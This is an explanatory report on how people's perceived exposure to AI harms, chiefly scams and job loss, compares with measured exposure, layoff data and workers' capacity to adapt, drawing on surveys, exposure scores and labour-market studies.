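# Perceived and actual exposure to AI harms: who worries, who is at risk, and where the two part

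## How worry and exposure are measured and compared

Perceived exposure to AI harms is the danger people think they face from AI. Actual exposure is how much AI systems, and people who misuse them, can affect those people's work, money or private lives. Pollsters measure perceived exposure with surveys, while economists, fraud investigators and safety researchers estimate actual exposure from job descriptions, crime reports, incident databases and forecasts. The two often differ. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, 80% of people aged 60 and over called scams a major threat, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 39. But the younger adults had lost money to scammers in 2025 about as often as the older ones.

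The comparison is only approximate, because Gallup asked how much of a threat scams pose to individuals in the United States, not to the respondent personally. The scams also included all kinds, not just those using AI. Victims said that 12% of them involved AI or a deepfake (a fabricated image, voice or video), though a victim may well fail to notice. Sound comparisons need terms with fixed meanings and some care in choosing which survey answer to compare with which fact.

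### Five terms

Exposure is how far an AI system, or somebody misusing one, can reach a person's work, money or life, whether or not harm follows. Someone who has posted hours of video online is exposed to a fraudster who clones voices, even if the fraudster never calls. Realised harm is harm that has happened and been counted, such as a layoff or a sum of money lost to fraud. Exposure can be much more common than realised harm. In Gallup's survey, 41% of adults said that scammers tried to reach them at least once a day, while 6%, or about 15 million people, said a scammer had deceived them out of money during the year. Groups with equal losses may also differ in exposure. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) shows that people aged 60 and over are more likely than younger adults to receive daily attempts.

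Vulnerability combines exposure with how severe a harm would be and how hard it would be to recover from. The median scam in Gallup's data cost $500. A household with savings can absorb that in a month, but 31% of US adults could cover no more than $500 from savings, according to Federal Reserve figures that Gallup cites. Among scammed households that earned less than $80,000 a year, 58% described the result as a severe or moderate hardship.

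Disaster planners treat exposure and vulnerability as separate. The glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines exposure as the situation of people and assets located where a hazard can strike (*Exposure*, 2017), and vulnerability as the conditions that make them more susceptible to damage (*Vulnerability*, 2017). A poor family on a hilltop may therefore be vulnerable to floods but not exposed to them. A definition of exposure that includes vulnerability suits AI harms better when the question is who needs protection, since a group needs it only if a harm can reach them and they are susceptible to damage.

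Perceived risk is how likely or serious people say a harm is, for themselves or for others. A nurse who puts the chance of losing their job to software at one in ten is stating a perceived risk, and so is a father who says deepfakes are a serious problem at schools other than his child's. Complacency is low perceived risk in a group whose measured vulnerability is high. Freelance translators would be complacent in this sense if their clients had begun to use machine translation, they had no savings or second trade, and most of them told a pollster that they were not worried. The term does not imply blame, since the translators may have had no way of knowing they were at risk.

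### Three kinds of survey question

The loosest kind of question is about general mood. Since 2021 Pew has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the full series, in percentages of all adults:

| Survey date | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
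|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after the release of ChatGPT. According to a footnote in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question opened with a short explanation of what AI programs do, so that year's 37% is not strictly comparable with later figures. This change can hardly explain the jump, though, since Pew used the same wording in 2022 and 2023. The overall share has stayed level since 2023, within the latest survey's margin of error of 1.8 points, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

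Respondents don't specify a harm, a victim or a period, so no rate of harm could show that 52% is too high or too low. One may be thinking of jobs and another of elections, and neither necessarily expects to be harmed personally. The answer options also weigh concern against excitement, so the share can rise when excitement falls, even if concern stays the same. Among adults under 30, the excited share fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026, and falling excitement may account for some of the change in the headline figure. The series is good evidence of how feelings have shifted and whose have shifted most, but it is nearly useless for judging whether people are right about their own danger.

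Pollsters get closer to measuring personal worry when they ask people about themselves. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, asked US workers to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they were worried about losing their own job to AI. The share who answered 4 or 5 rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later. In the second survey, 60% expected AI-related layoffs or a smaller workforce in their own industry. Pollsters would therefore have reported much more alarm if they had asked only about the industry than if they had asked only about the respondent's own job.

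Worry mixes how likely people think a harm is with how badly it would affect them, so it can't be read as a probability. A single parent with a mortgage may reasonably worry more about a 3% chance of redundancy than a colleague near retirement worries about a 10% chance. Survey results also depend on wording. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 40% of white-collar workers and 29% of manual and service workers thought it certain, very likely or somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years. This does not contradict the Boston figure, because the question covers a long period and asks about likelihood instead of worry. Workers may also interpret the answers differently, with "somewhat likely" meaning one chance in five to one worker and three in five to another.

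Asking people for a probability removes much of this ambiguity. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that generative AI would cause them to lose their job within two years. The average answer was 20%, which researchers can compare with a layoff rate because both are shares of people over a known period. Dickerson and Green (2012) also found that numerical scales predicted later job loss better than verbal ones. The average can still mislead, because answers varied widely. Of the workers in the Hartley survey who did not use AI on the job, 53% put their chance below 5%, while a tenth of those who did use it put theirs above 50%.

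### Three yardsticks for "actual"

The other side of the comparison is no simpler, because nobody observes risk directly. Researchers use a stand-in.

Studies of work usually use technical exposure as a stand-in for exposure to harm. Economists score each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do, or how many people already use AI to do. These scores measure potential effects rather than actual harm, and Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations. The scores also rank occupations differently. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared eleven of them across 22 broad occupational groups using rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the groups in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Measures based on use of Anthropic's models had correlations above 0.85 with one another, but only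 0.43 to 0.79 with measures based on Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and a population survey. A group's rank therefore depends partly on which users the researcher studied.

Records of harm cover events that actually happened, but only those that somebody reported. Victims reported just 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, or to federal law enforcement. Gallup estimates total losses for 2025 at $68 billion, against $16 billion in the FTC's complaint data. The 95% confidence interval for Gallup's estimate is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, but even the bottom of that range is about twice the FTC total. Victims also reported only about 3% of scams that cost less than $125 to federal bodies, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more, so the typical scam in official records is larger than the typical scam overall.

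Records of harms from AI systems themselves are thinner still. Most public databases of AI incidents collect news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that such databases miss whatever the press does not cover and overrepresent large English-speaking companies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely companies have deployed the system, and how often each use does harm, so a rising count may reflect a change in any of these.

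A test case by Mengesha and colleagues shows how unreliable a count of harms can be. They searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two cases, both individual suicides. For 2025 they found between about 10,000 and 110,000, from only twelve entries, three of which were composites that drew on sources such as an OpenAI statement about its users. Even the low figure implies a five-thousandfold increase, which is not a credible estimate of how much the harm grew. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately, comparing how fast each grows, and giving no estimate where the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

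Scores and records cannot measure future harm, so researchers turn to expert forecasts, which can be wrong in ways that matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 tournament with 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Accuracy on the short-term questions was not linked to any particular view of long-term risk, so a good record so far is little help in choosing whose long-range warnings to trust. Forecasts over a single year have done better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking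 skill. All of these forecasts are about what AI can do, and estimating how many people it will hurt requires a further, less certain step.

### Level errors and ranking errors

Comparing perceived risk with a measure of actual risk can reveal two kinds of error, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose three groups of workers face true yearly risks of 2%, 4% and 8% of losing their jobs to AI, and a pollster asks each group to estimate its own risk.

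| Group | True yearly risk | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| B | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| C | 8% | 14% | 6 points |

A group makes a level error when its average estimate of its risk is too high or too low. All three groups in the table overestimate their risk, group A by a factor of five. A ranking error occurs when groups at greater risk do not worry more than groups at lesser risk, and the table contains none. The workers' estimates do, however, understate the differences between groups. Group C's true risk is four times group A's, but its estimate is only 1.4 times as high.

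Suppose that group C had answered 9% instead of 14%. Its level error would be only one point, but the three groups together would show a ranking error, because the workers in most danger would be the least worried. Individuals can make a similar error. As *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* explains, someone may judge their own chance of an illness correctly and still believe, wrongly, that it is lower than that of other people of the same age and sex.

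Detecting a level error requires stated probabilities and a harm rate for the same harm over the same period, and for AI the harm rate is usually missing. Detecting a ranking error requires only answers on a worry scale and a rough order of who is most exposed. The errors also have different consequences. If someone told all three groups in the table their true risks, group C would relax along with the others, although it has the most reason to prepare.

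Research on ordinary unemployment suggests that the pattern in the table is realistic. Dickerson and Green found that employees on average overestimated their chance of losing their job, but that their answers still helped predict who would lose one. *Can workers predict actual labour market outcomes* (2021), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, compared each worker's estimate with a statistical model's. Most workers persistently guessed too high, though some were persistently too low.

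### A grid of worry and vulnerability

For policy questions, the useful comparison is often between worry and vulnerability, because vulnerability includes how badly a harm would affect someone. Rating each as low or high gives four combinations.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| High perceived risk | More worried than endangered | Worried with good reason |
| Low perceived risk | At ease with good reason | Endangered but at ease (complacent) |

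Risk communication has long distinguished danger from worry. Peter Sandman (2003), a consultant in the field, sorted public warnings by hazard, meaning how much harm a risk is likely to do, and outrage, meaning how upset it is likely to make people. The task is to alert people when hazard is high and outrage is low, and to calm them when the reverse is true. Sandman holds that the correlation between hazard and outrage is extremely low, so how upset people are tells us almost nothing about how much danger they are in.

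People who misjudge their risk tend to overestimate some risks and underestimate others. The job-loss studies find mostly overestimates. *Discordance Between Perceived Risk and Cardiovascular Health in Women of Reproductive Age* compared women's perceived risk of heart disease with a measure of their heart health and found that 56.8% underestimated their risk and 2.2% overestimated it. Neither pattern necessarily holds for AI harms.

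How people are classified also depends heavily on where the researcher draws the line between low and high. In the invented example, all three groups count as worried if the line is at 5%, but only group C does if it is at 13%. The Boston researchers drew theirs between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. If they had counted a 3 as worry, some of their workers would have moved up a row in the grid with the same answers.

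## Workers' fear of losing their jobs, against exposure and layoffs

Job loss is the AI harm with the most evidence on both perceived and actual exposure. Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of workers about the risk to their own jobs, and economists have scored almost every occupation in the United States by how much of its work AI could do. Workers in more exposed jobs worry more, so as a group they are not badly wrong about which jobs are more exposed. Their average estimate of the risk of losing their jobs looks high compared with layoffs from 2023 to 2025, but it covers a two-year period that has not ended. Both findings depend on exposure scores, and the researchers who build them disagree widely about who is exposed.

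### How researchers build an exposure score

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Researchers rate tasks instead of whole jobs because a technology can speed up one part of a job without changing the rest. They then average the ratings, giving more weight to the tasks that matter most or take the most time.

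The most widely used exposure ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock released in 2023. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a large language model would at least halve the time a worker needs to do each task at the same quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would do that, 0.5 if the worker would also need software built around the model or a model that can read images, and 0 if even those would not halve the time. A job's beta score is the average over its tasks. The scores are judgements of what AI could do, so a task can score 1 even if nobody has ever used AI for it.

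Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its measure of exposure on how people use them. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) matched work-related Claude traffic to the same list of tasks. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), a task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 matching uses in the sample and a beta rating of 0.5 or more. Tasks that meet both conditions score between 0.5 and 1. The score is higher when users hand the task over completely than when they work through it with Claude's help. A job's observed exposure is the time-weighted average of its task scores.

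Take an invented events coordinator with four tasks.

| Task | Share of working time | Beta rating | Claude uses in the sample | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters and programmes | 40% | 1 | 5,000 | 0.8 |
| Update bookings in the company's own system | 30% | 0.5 | 60 | 0 |
| Check invoices against contracts | 10% | 1 | 900 | 0.5 |
| Meet clients and inspect venues | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

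The beta score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. Observed exposure is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.37, with bookings counted as zero because they fall short of 100 uses. A researcher who calls a job exposed when it scores above 0.5 would count the coordinator as exposed on the beta score but not on observed exposure. The coordinator can't tell from either score whether the employer will cut the post. If letters take half the time, the company may run more events with the same staff or the same number of events with fewer staff.

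Beta can overstate present exposure because the software that a task needs may not exist yet, while observed exposure can understate it because lawyers who use a specialist legal product, for example, never appear in Claude's records. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and his co-authors matched had an observed value above zero, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the beta filter alone sets about 44% of tasks to zero. Because of that filter, the two scores are not independent checks on each other.

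### How much the choice of rater matters

Giving half weight to tasks that need extra software is a convention. The events coordinator would score 0.5 if those tasks had no weight and 0.8 if they had full weight. Mouchel and colleagues varied the weight in the same way for the whole US workforce. They found 5.5 million workers in occupations that score above 0.5 with no weight, 36.2 million with half weight and 74.1 million with full weight. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it represents how much software that nobody has built should count toward today's score.

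Exposure scores depend as much on which model rates the tasks as on the rating rule. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine language models rate the same British tasks under the same instructions. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the beta method with three newer models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. Agreement between raters fell as low as 57%. According to Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, accountants score as highly exposed when Anthropic's Claude 4.5 does the rating and much less so when Google's Gemini 2.5 does. Ratings can also vary within one model. When Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence,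 Not Model Priors*, changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, more than 20% of the task labels changed.

The order of occupations is steadier than their scores. Henseke's nine raters put British jobs in similar orders, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, and rerunning one model with a different random seed left the ranking almost unchanged. But much of this agreement comes from the easy distinction between physical work and desk work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Its scores correlate above 0.91 with beta across all tasks, but only 0.38 to 0.43 among tasks that remain after a filter for physical work. Some of that drop is expected because the two scores measure different things, but the order of office jobs is still unstable.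 When Mouchel and colleagues had seven models re-rate tasks using recent news and research, and weighted the models by how well they matched Claude usage, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

Exposure scores from different periods agree even less. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Frank and others that compared a decade of exposure measures and found them weakly and sometimes negatively correlated. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five did much better.

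The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has adopted a cautious version of the same remedy. For *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published with its 2025–35 projections, BLS converted five scores into percentile ranks, took the median of the three theoretical measures and the median of the two based on usage, and sorted occupations into four groups from low to very high exposure. BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment and that "low" does not mean safe.

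This limits how well the scores can be used to judge whether workers' fears are justified. They can support a comparison between broad groups, such as office staff and manual workers, but not a claim that a particular number of workers ought to be worried, or that accountants should worry more than paralegals.

### More exposed workers do worry more

Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 US respondents in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. Workers in occupations with higher beta exposure scores put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 21% on average, against 16% for those in less exposed occupations. Fear therefore rises with exposure, but nobody knows the true risks, so nobody can tell whether the five-point gap is too narrow. Workers who used AI on the job put the chance at 25%, and those who did not put it at 18%. This second comparison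 is limited because until March 2026 the survey asked the question only of people who already used AI at work, so the figure for non-users comes from a single wave.

In *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs of Oxford and Google DeepMind found that 40% of white-collar workers expected AI or automation to replace them, compared with 29% of manual workers. Jacobs pooled four countries, and the online sample in India was 84% white-collar, compared with 65% to 71% elsewhere, so Indian respondents made up a larger share of the white-collar group than of the manual group. They were also unusually concerned about automation, so part of the 11-point gap may reflect differences between countries rather than kinds of work. The white-collar group also combines managers and professionals with clerks and salespeople, whose prospects may be quite different.

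Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) links worry expressed in open-ended interviews with Claude users to the company's own usage data. For each ten-point increase in a job's observed exposure, the share of respondents who described a threat to their own role rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

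A program built on Claude read respondents' interview answers, inferred their occupations, and counted them as worried if they described their role as under threat now or soon. Interviewers did not ask how likely they were to lose their jobs, so somebody who was afraid but talked about something else counts as unworried. All respondents had personal Claude accounts and chose to reply, which leaves out people who avoid AI and may fear it most. The exposure scores also come from what Claude users do, so the study could miss a threat from systems they seldom use.

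Anthropic asked more directly in its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026. It had about 9,700 respondents estimate the share of their own tasks that AI could do entirely by itself, and linked their answers to their recent use of Claude. The estimates rose with both the theoretical and the observed exposure scores of the respondent's occupation, and on average fell between the two. This is the clearest sign that workers have some idea how exposed they are. But the sample is far from typical, since 30% of respondents worked in computing, which employs 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

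Workers' fears match their exposure to AI less closely across industries. Bracha and colleagues found that worry about losing one's own job was most common in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%), and among the least common in education (2%). Yet Hartley's team found that education was among the industries that used AI most at work. Education workers may be misjudging their relative risk, or they may be judging it well, if teachers use AI to plan lessons and reasonably expect schools to keep employing them. The Boston survey reached only about 1,300 household heads, too few to draw firm conclusions about any one industry.

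### Whether using AI teaches workers to fear it

Hartley and colleagues propose that exposed workers are more afraid of losing their jobs, even though they have seen few layoffs, because people learn by doing. A worker who watches an AI system carry out a central part of the job learns that it can, and starts to doubt that the employer needs both the worker and the system.

The researchers offer two findings in support. Among workers who use AI, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing their job, even among people of similar age, sex, race and education in the same broad occupational group. The effect is modest, since the median user spends only five hours a week with AI. Users with below-median fear were more likely to use AI for writing than those with above-median fear (48.5% against 33.9%), while the more fearful group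 was more likely to use it for technology design (18.9% against 12.9%) and programming (16.9% against 12.8%). The researchers suggest that workers see AI as help when it drafts text and as a replacement when it designs and codes.

The survey did not ask which tasks were central to each person's job, so the researchers inferred this. Causation could also run the other way. An employer who plans to cut staff may press everyone to use AI, and anxious employees may practise with it to protect themselves.

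Other surveys have found different patterns, partly because they measured both use and worry differently.

| Survey | Measure of AI use | Measure of worry | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | Hours a week | Stated chance of losing the job to AI within two years | Worry rises with use |
| Bracha and colleagues | Agreement that AI has made the worker more productive | Agreement that they worry about losing their job to AI | Worry is highest in the middle |
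| Anthropic, interviews | Speed-up that the respondent described | Threat to own role that the respondent described | Worry is high among those AI slowed down, then rises with speed-up |
| Anthropic, Economic Index Survey | Share of sessions that hand Claude a whole task | Expected effect of AI on own work | Heavier delegators are more optimistic |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that workers become afraid by watching AI complete whole tasks. The workers who delegated most expected AI to take on more of their work, but they were also more hopeful about their pay, their job security and their chances of finding another job. Anthropic can't rule out that people already enthusiastic about AI delegate more, though the result hardly changed when its researchers controlled for how long each person had used Claude.

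In the Boston results, fear of job loss peaked among people who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive. An estimated 21.2% of them feared for their jobs, compared with 6.4% of those who strongly disagreed and 6.1% of those who strongly agreed. The neutral group was also the most likely to report new and unmanageable demands at work, at 19%, which suggests they feared falling behind more than they feared the software itself.

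In Anthropic's interviews, the pattern was nearly the reverse, with the most worry among people AI had slowed down or greatly sped up. The two results conflict partly because the low ends of the two scales hold different people. The workers who strongly disagreed in the Boston data made up 47% of those analysed, and most had given no tasks to AI. The people AI had slowed down in Anthropic's interviews included artists and writers who found it a poor tool but still feared it would flood their market.

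The Boston figure is fragile at the upper end because the strong agreers were only 6% of the sample analysed, or fewer than 80 people. There may also be a real difference between feeling more productive, which makes a worker more valuable, and finishing tasks sooner, which can leave the employer needing fewer hours. None of the four surveys assigned AI use at random, so the learning-by-doing account remains a plausible reading of one survey's correlations.

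### A 20% chance within two years

Comparing workers' expectations with the ordinary rate of job loss helps show whether they overestimate the danger. In 2024 US workers put the chance of losing their job for any reason within twelve months at 13% on average, according to New York Fed survey data that Hartley and colleagues cite. The actual rate over one year was 16% in a Census Bureau survey that follows the same households over time, so workers slightly underestimated their risk of ordinary job loss.

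The 20% that workers gave for generative AI alone is slightly more than the actual two-year rate of job loss from all causes, according to Hartley and colleagues. Their one-year figure of 16% suggests a somewhat higher two-year rate. If the second year's losses fall at random, about 29% of workers (1 − 0.84 × 0.84) lose a job within two years. A two-year rate below 20% would mean that the second year's losses fell mainly on people who had already lost a job in the first. On either figure, the average worker expects job losses from AI alone to be at least two-thirds as large as current losses from all causes.

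Few workers, however, gave estimates near the average. The typical non-user's estimate was below 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the non-users' average up to 18%. Similarly, in Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, only 10% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, slightly below the yearly rate at which Americans actually do. Of that 10%, 38% pointed to AI, so roughly 4% of all respondents expected to lose their job to AI in the coming year. Respondents were, however, rather more worried about their colleagues than about themselves. If workers misjudge the overall level of risk, a small part of the workforce accounts for most of the error.

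### What the layoff data can rule out

Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out". They use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. For example, if job postings for paralegals had fallen by 20% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 while postings for cooks had fallen by 10%, the extra ten percentage points would be the estimated effect of AI, assuming that postings for both occupations would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

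Every occupation had some exposure to AI, so the researchers treated the beta score as a dose and tested whether occupations with higher scores changed more. They used monthly data on about 85 occupational groups. The outcomes were online job postings up to February 2025, and moves from work into unemployment or out of the labour force up to November 2025. To make the results easier to read, they reported them per ten points of AI adoption, as predicted from beta.

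For every ten points, postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers who moved into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a base of about 1.1%. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. The confidence intervals exclude a relative fall of more than about 8% in postings and a rise of more than about 0.37 points in monthly job loss. According to Hartley and colleagues, this rules out displacement close to what people fear.

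The interval for job loss rules out less than this suggests. An extra 0.37 points a month is a third more than the usual rate, and it adds up to nearly nine points over 24 months if few people lose a job twice. The ten points of adoption correspond to about 0.3 on the beta scale, roughly the gap between the lowest-paid and highest-paid fifths of US workers in Mouchel and colleagues' figures. In the survey, workers in more exposed jobs rated their own risk only five points higher than workers in less exposed jobs rated theirs. A real difference of that size could exist without the test detecting it.

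The design also measures only differences between occupations, so the estimate would be zero if AI destroyed the same proportion of jobs in every occupation. That is unlikely because AI's uses are so uneven, but it means the test bears more directly on the five-point gap than on the 20% average.

The result also depends on which exposure score is used. When the researchers replaced beta with Anthropic's observed exposure, postings fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption, a result significant at the 1% level. They give this little weight because firms that already want to cut labour costs may be the quickest to adopt AI, in which case weak demand for workers would precede adoption. The objection is reasonable, but beta reflects what raters thought GPT-4 could do in 2023 and may be too imprecise to identify the occupations where firms have since put AI to work.

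Yin and colleagues compared AI exposure with employment in US counties and found a significant fall in employment using one model's exposure ratings, but an insignificant rise using another's. Yin urges researchers in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) to publish the whole range of plausible estimates, since a worker who reads that their occupation is "highly exposed" may reasonably conclude that their job is in danger.

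The largest difficulty is timing. The survey first asked all workers the question in March 2026, and it covered the following two years, so their forecasts run to March 2028. AI users gave the earliest answers in 2025, and even those forecasts run into 2027. The postings data end in February 2025, before anyone had answered the question. The study therefore shows that large losses had not appeared by the time workers made their forecasts, but it can't show that the forecasts were wrong. Its authors accept that workers may be correctly anticipating losses that have not arrived. Hartley is more careful in a September 2026 summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026), which says that substantial disruption in the aggregate is "not yet visible".

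Most evidence on the whole economy is consistent with that wording. Hartley and colleagues cite California unemployment-insurance claims and a New York Fed study of job postings that support it. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no effect in aggregate employment data either. The Yale researchers also raised the possibility of "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

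The State of AI (2026) reports that AI was the reason US employers gave most often for job cuts in each of the three months to May 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Such counts cover announced cuts and the reasons employers choose to give, so they are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. But workers hear about these announcements, which may be a large part of why they are afraid.

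### Young workers and the jobs nobody offers

Layoff figures leave out people whom employers never hire, and the best-known evidence of harm concerns them. In the first version of their paper, as reported by Reason (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, and that the number of software developers of that age fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Hartley's layoff measure would miss much of this, because a graduate who never gets a first job can't move from work into unemployment. Hartley's postings data would catch some of it, but they count vacancies by occupation without separating junior posts from senior ones.

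Factors other than AI may explain some or all of the fall. Reason points out that hiring was unusually high in 2022, so any count that starts there is likely to show a decline. Remote work may be another cause. Jobs that people do on a computer are both exposed to language models and easy to do from home, so a change that affects remote-friendly jobs can look like an effect of AI exposure. Henseke and colleagues cite research by Lambert and Schindler in which the scope for remote work, not exposure to AI, explains the decline in early-career hiring.

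In their own British data, new job postings up to June 2026 fell in more exposed occupations relative to others, whichever of the nine raters' exposure scores they used. When they allowed remote-friendly occupations to follow their own path over time, postings instead rose significantly with exposure for seven of the nine raters. Pay in exposed occupations also slipped relative to pay elsewhere for every rater, but that decline began before ChatGPT's release.

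By contrast, Lund and colleagues describe work by Dominski and Lee, who re-scored US occupations as AI systems improved instead of relying on the 2023 ratings. Between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, a ten-point rise in exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and slightly shorter hours. These are only associations, and they are much larger than most other studies would suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found a less dramatic pattern in official US data. Since the arrival of language models, the rates at which workers find jobs and switch between them have fallen more for those with high exposure. People may keep their jobs but find them harder to replace, which would make a later layoff more harmful, especially for workers with little adaptive capacity.

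According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), AI's effect on total employment is probably small, but it may be partly responsible for the hard job market facing new graduates.

Young workers themselves are more certain. According to Economic Innovation Group (2026), which published a reply to the Stanford study, surveys find that most recent graduates believe AI is reducing the number of entry-level positions in their field. In both of Anthropic's surveys, early-career respondents were more concerned about losing their jobs than experienced ones, and reported that AI could do a larger share of their work. If the Stanford finding holds up, early-career workers are both the most worried group and the one AI has hurt most so far. If remote work explains the finding instead, they have noticed a real loss but attributed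 it to the wrong cause.

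## Clerical workers: high exposure and little room to adapt

Losing a job harms some workers far more than others. A 28-year-old software developer with savings and many employers nearby may find new work within weeks, while a 60-year-old secretary in a small town may never find any. Exposure scores don't account for this difference. A newer index is meant to measure it, and it shows that the US workers who combine high exposure with the poorest prospects of recovery are mostly secretaries and office clerks. It is harder to say whether they worry less than their position warrants, because the main surveys do not report their answers separately.

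### How the adaptive capacity index works

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. They chose the score's four components because earlier studies of layoffs linked each one to the cost of losing a job.

| Component | How they measure it for an occupation | Evidence from earlier studies |
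|---|---|---|
| Net liquid wealth | Median wealth, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | Workers with savings can search for longer, but their next job pays little or no more |
| Skill transferability | Average similarity to the skills used in other occupations | Ten extra points of transferability go with earnings losses 1–4% smaller |
| Local job density | Workers per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers are | In Sweden, displaced workers lost more earnings in sparsely populated areas |
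| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score | US workers aged 55–64 were 16 points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35–44 |

The age effect also appears in recent Census Bureau data. Among 1,425 displaced workers, *Too fast to adjust* (2026) found that 4% of those aged 20–34 had left the labour force after claiming unemployment insurance or doing other paid work, compared with 6% of those aged 35–54 and 18% of those aged 55–67.

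To calculate skill transferability, Manning and Aguirre use O\*NET ratings to build a profile of the skills and activities that matter in each occupation, then measure how closely each pair of profiles matches. An occupation's score is its average match with the others, with more weight given to occupations that employ more people and to those the BLS expects to grow by 2034. The growth weighting has little effect. For example, if half the jobs open to a secretary are a 0.9 match and will shrink by 10%, while the other half are a 0.6 match and will grow by 10%, the weighted average is 0.735, compared with 0.75 unweighted.

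The formula also ignores whether AI can do the work in the new job. It gives secretaries credit for skills they could use as receptionists or payroll clerks, although both occupations are also in the most exposed quarter. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that even the average worker recovers only about a quarter of their relative wage losses from AI by changing occupation.

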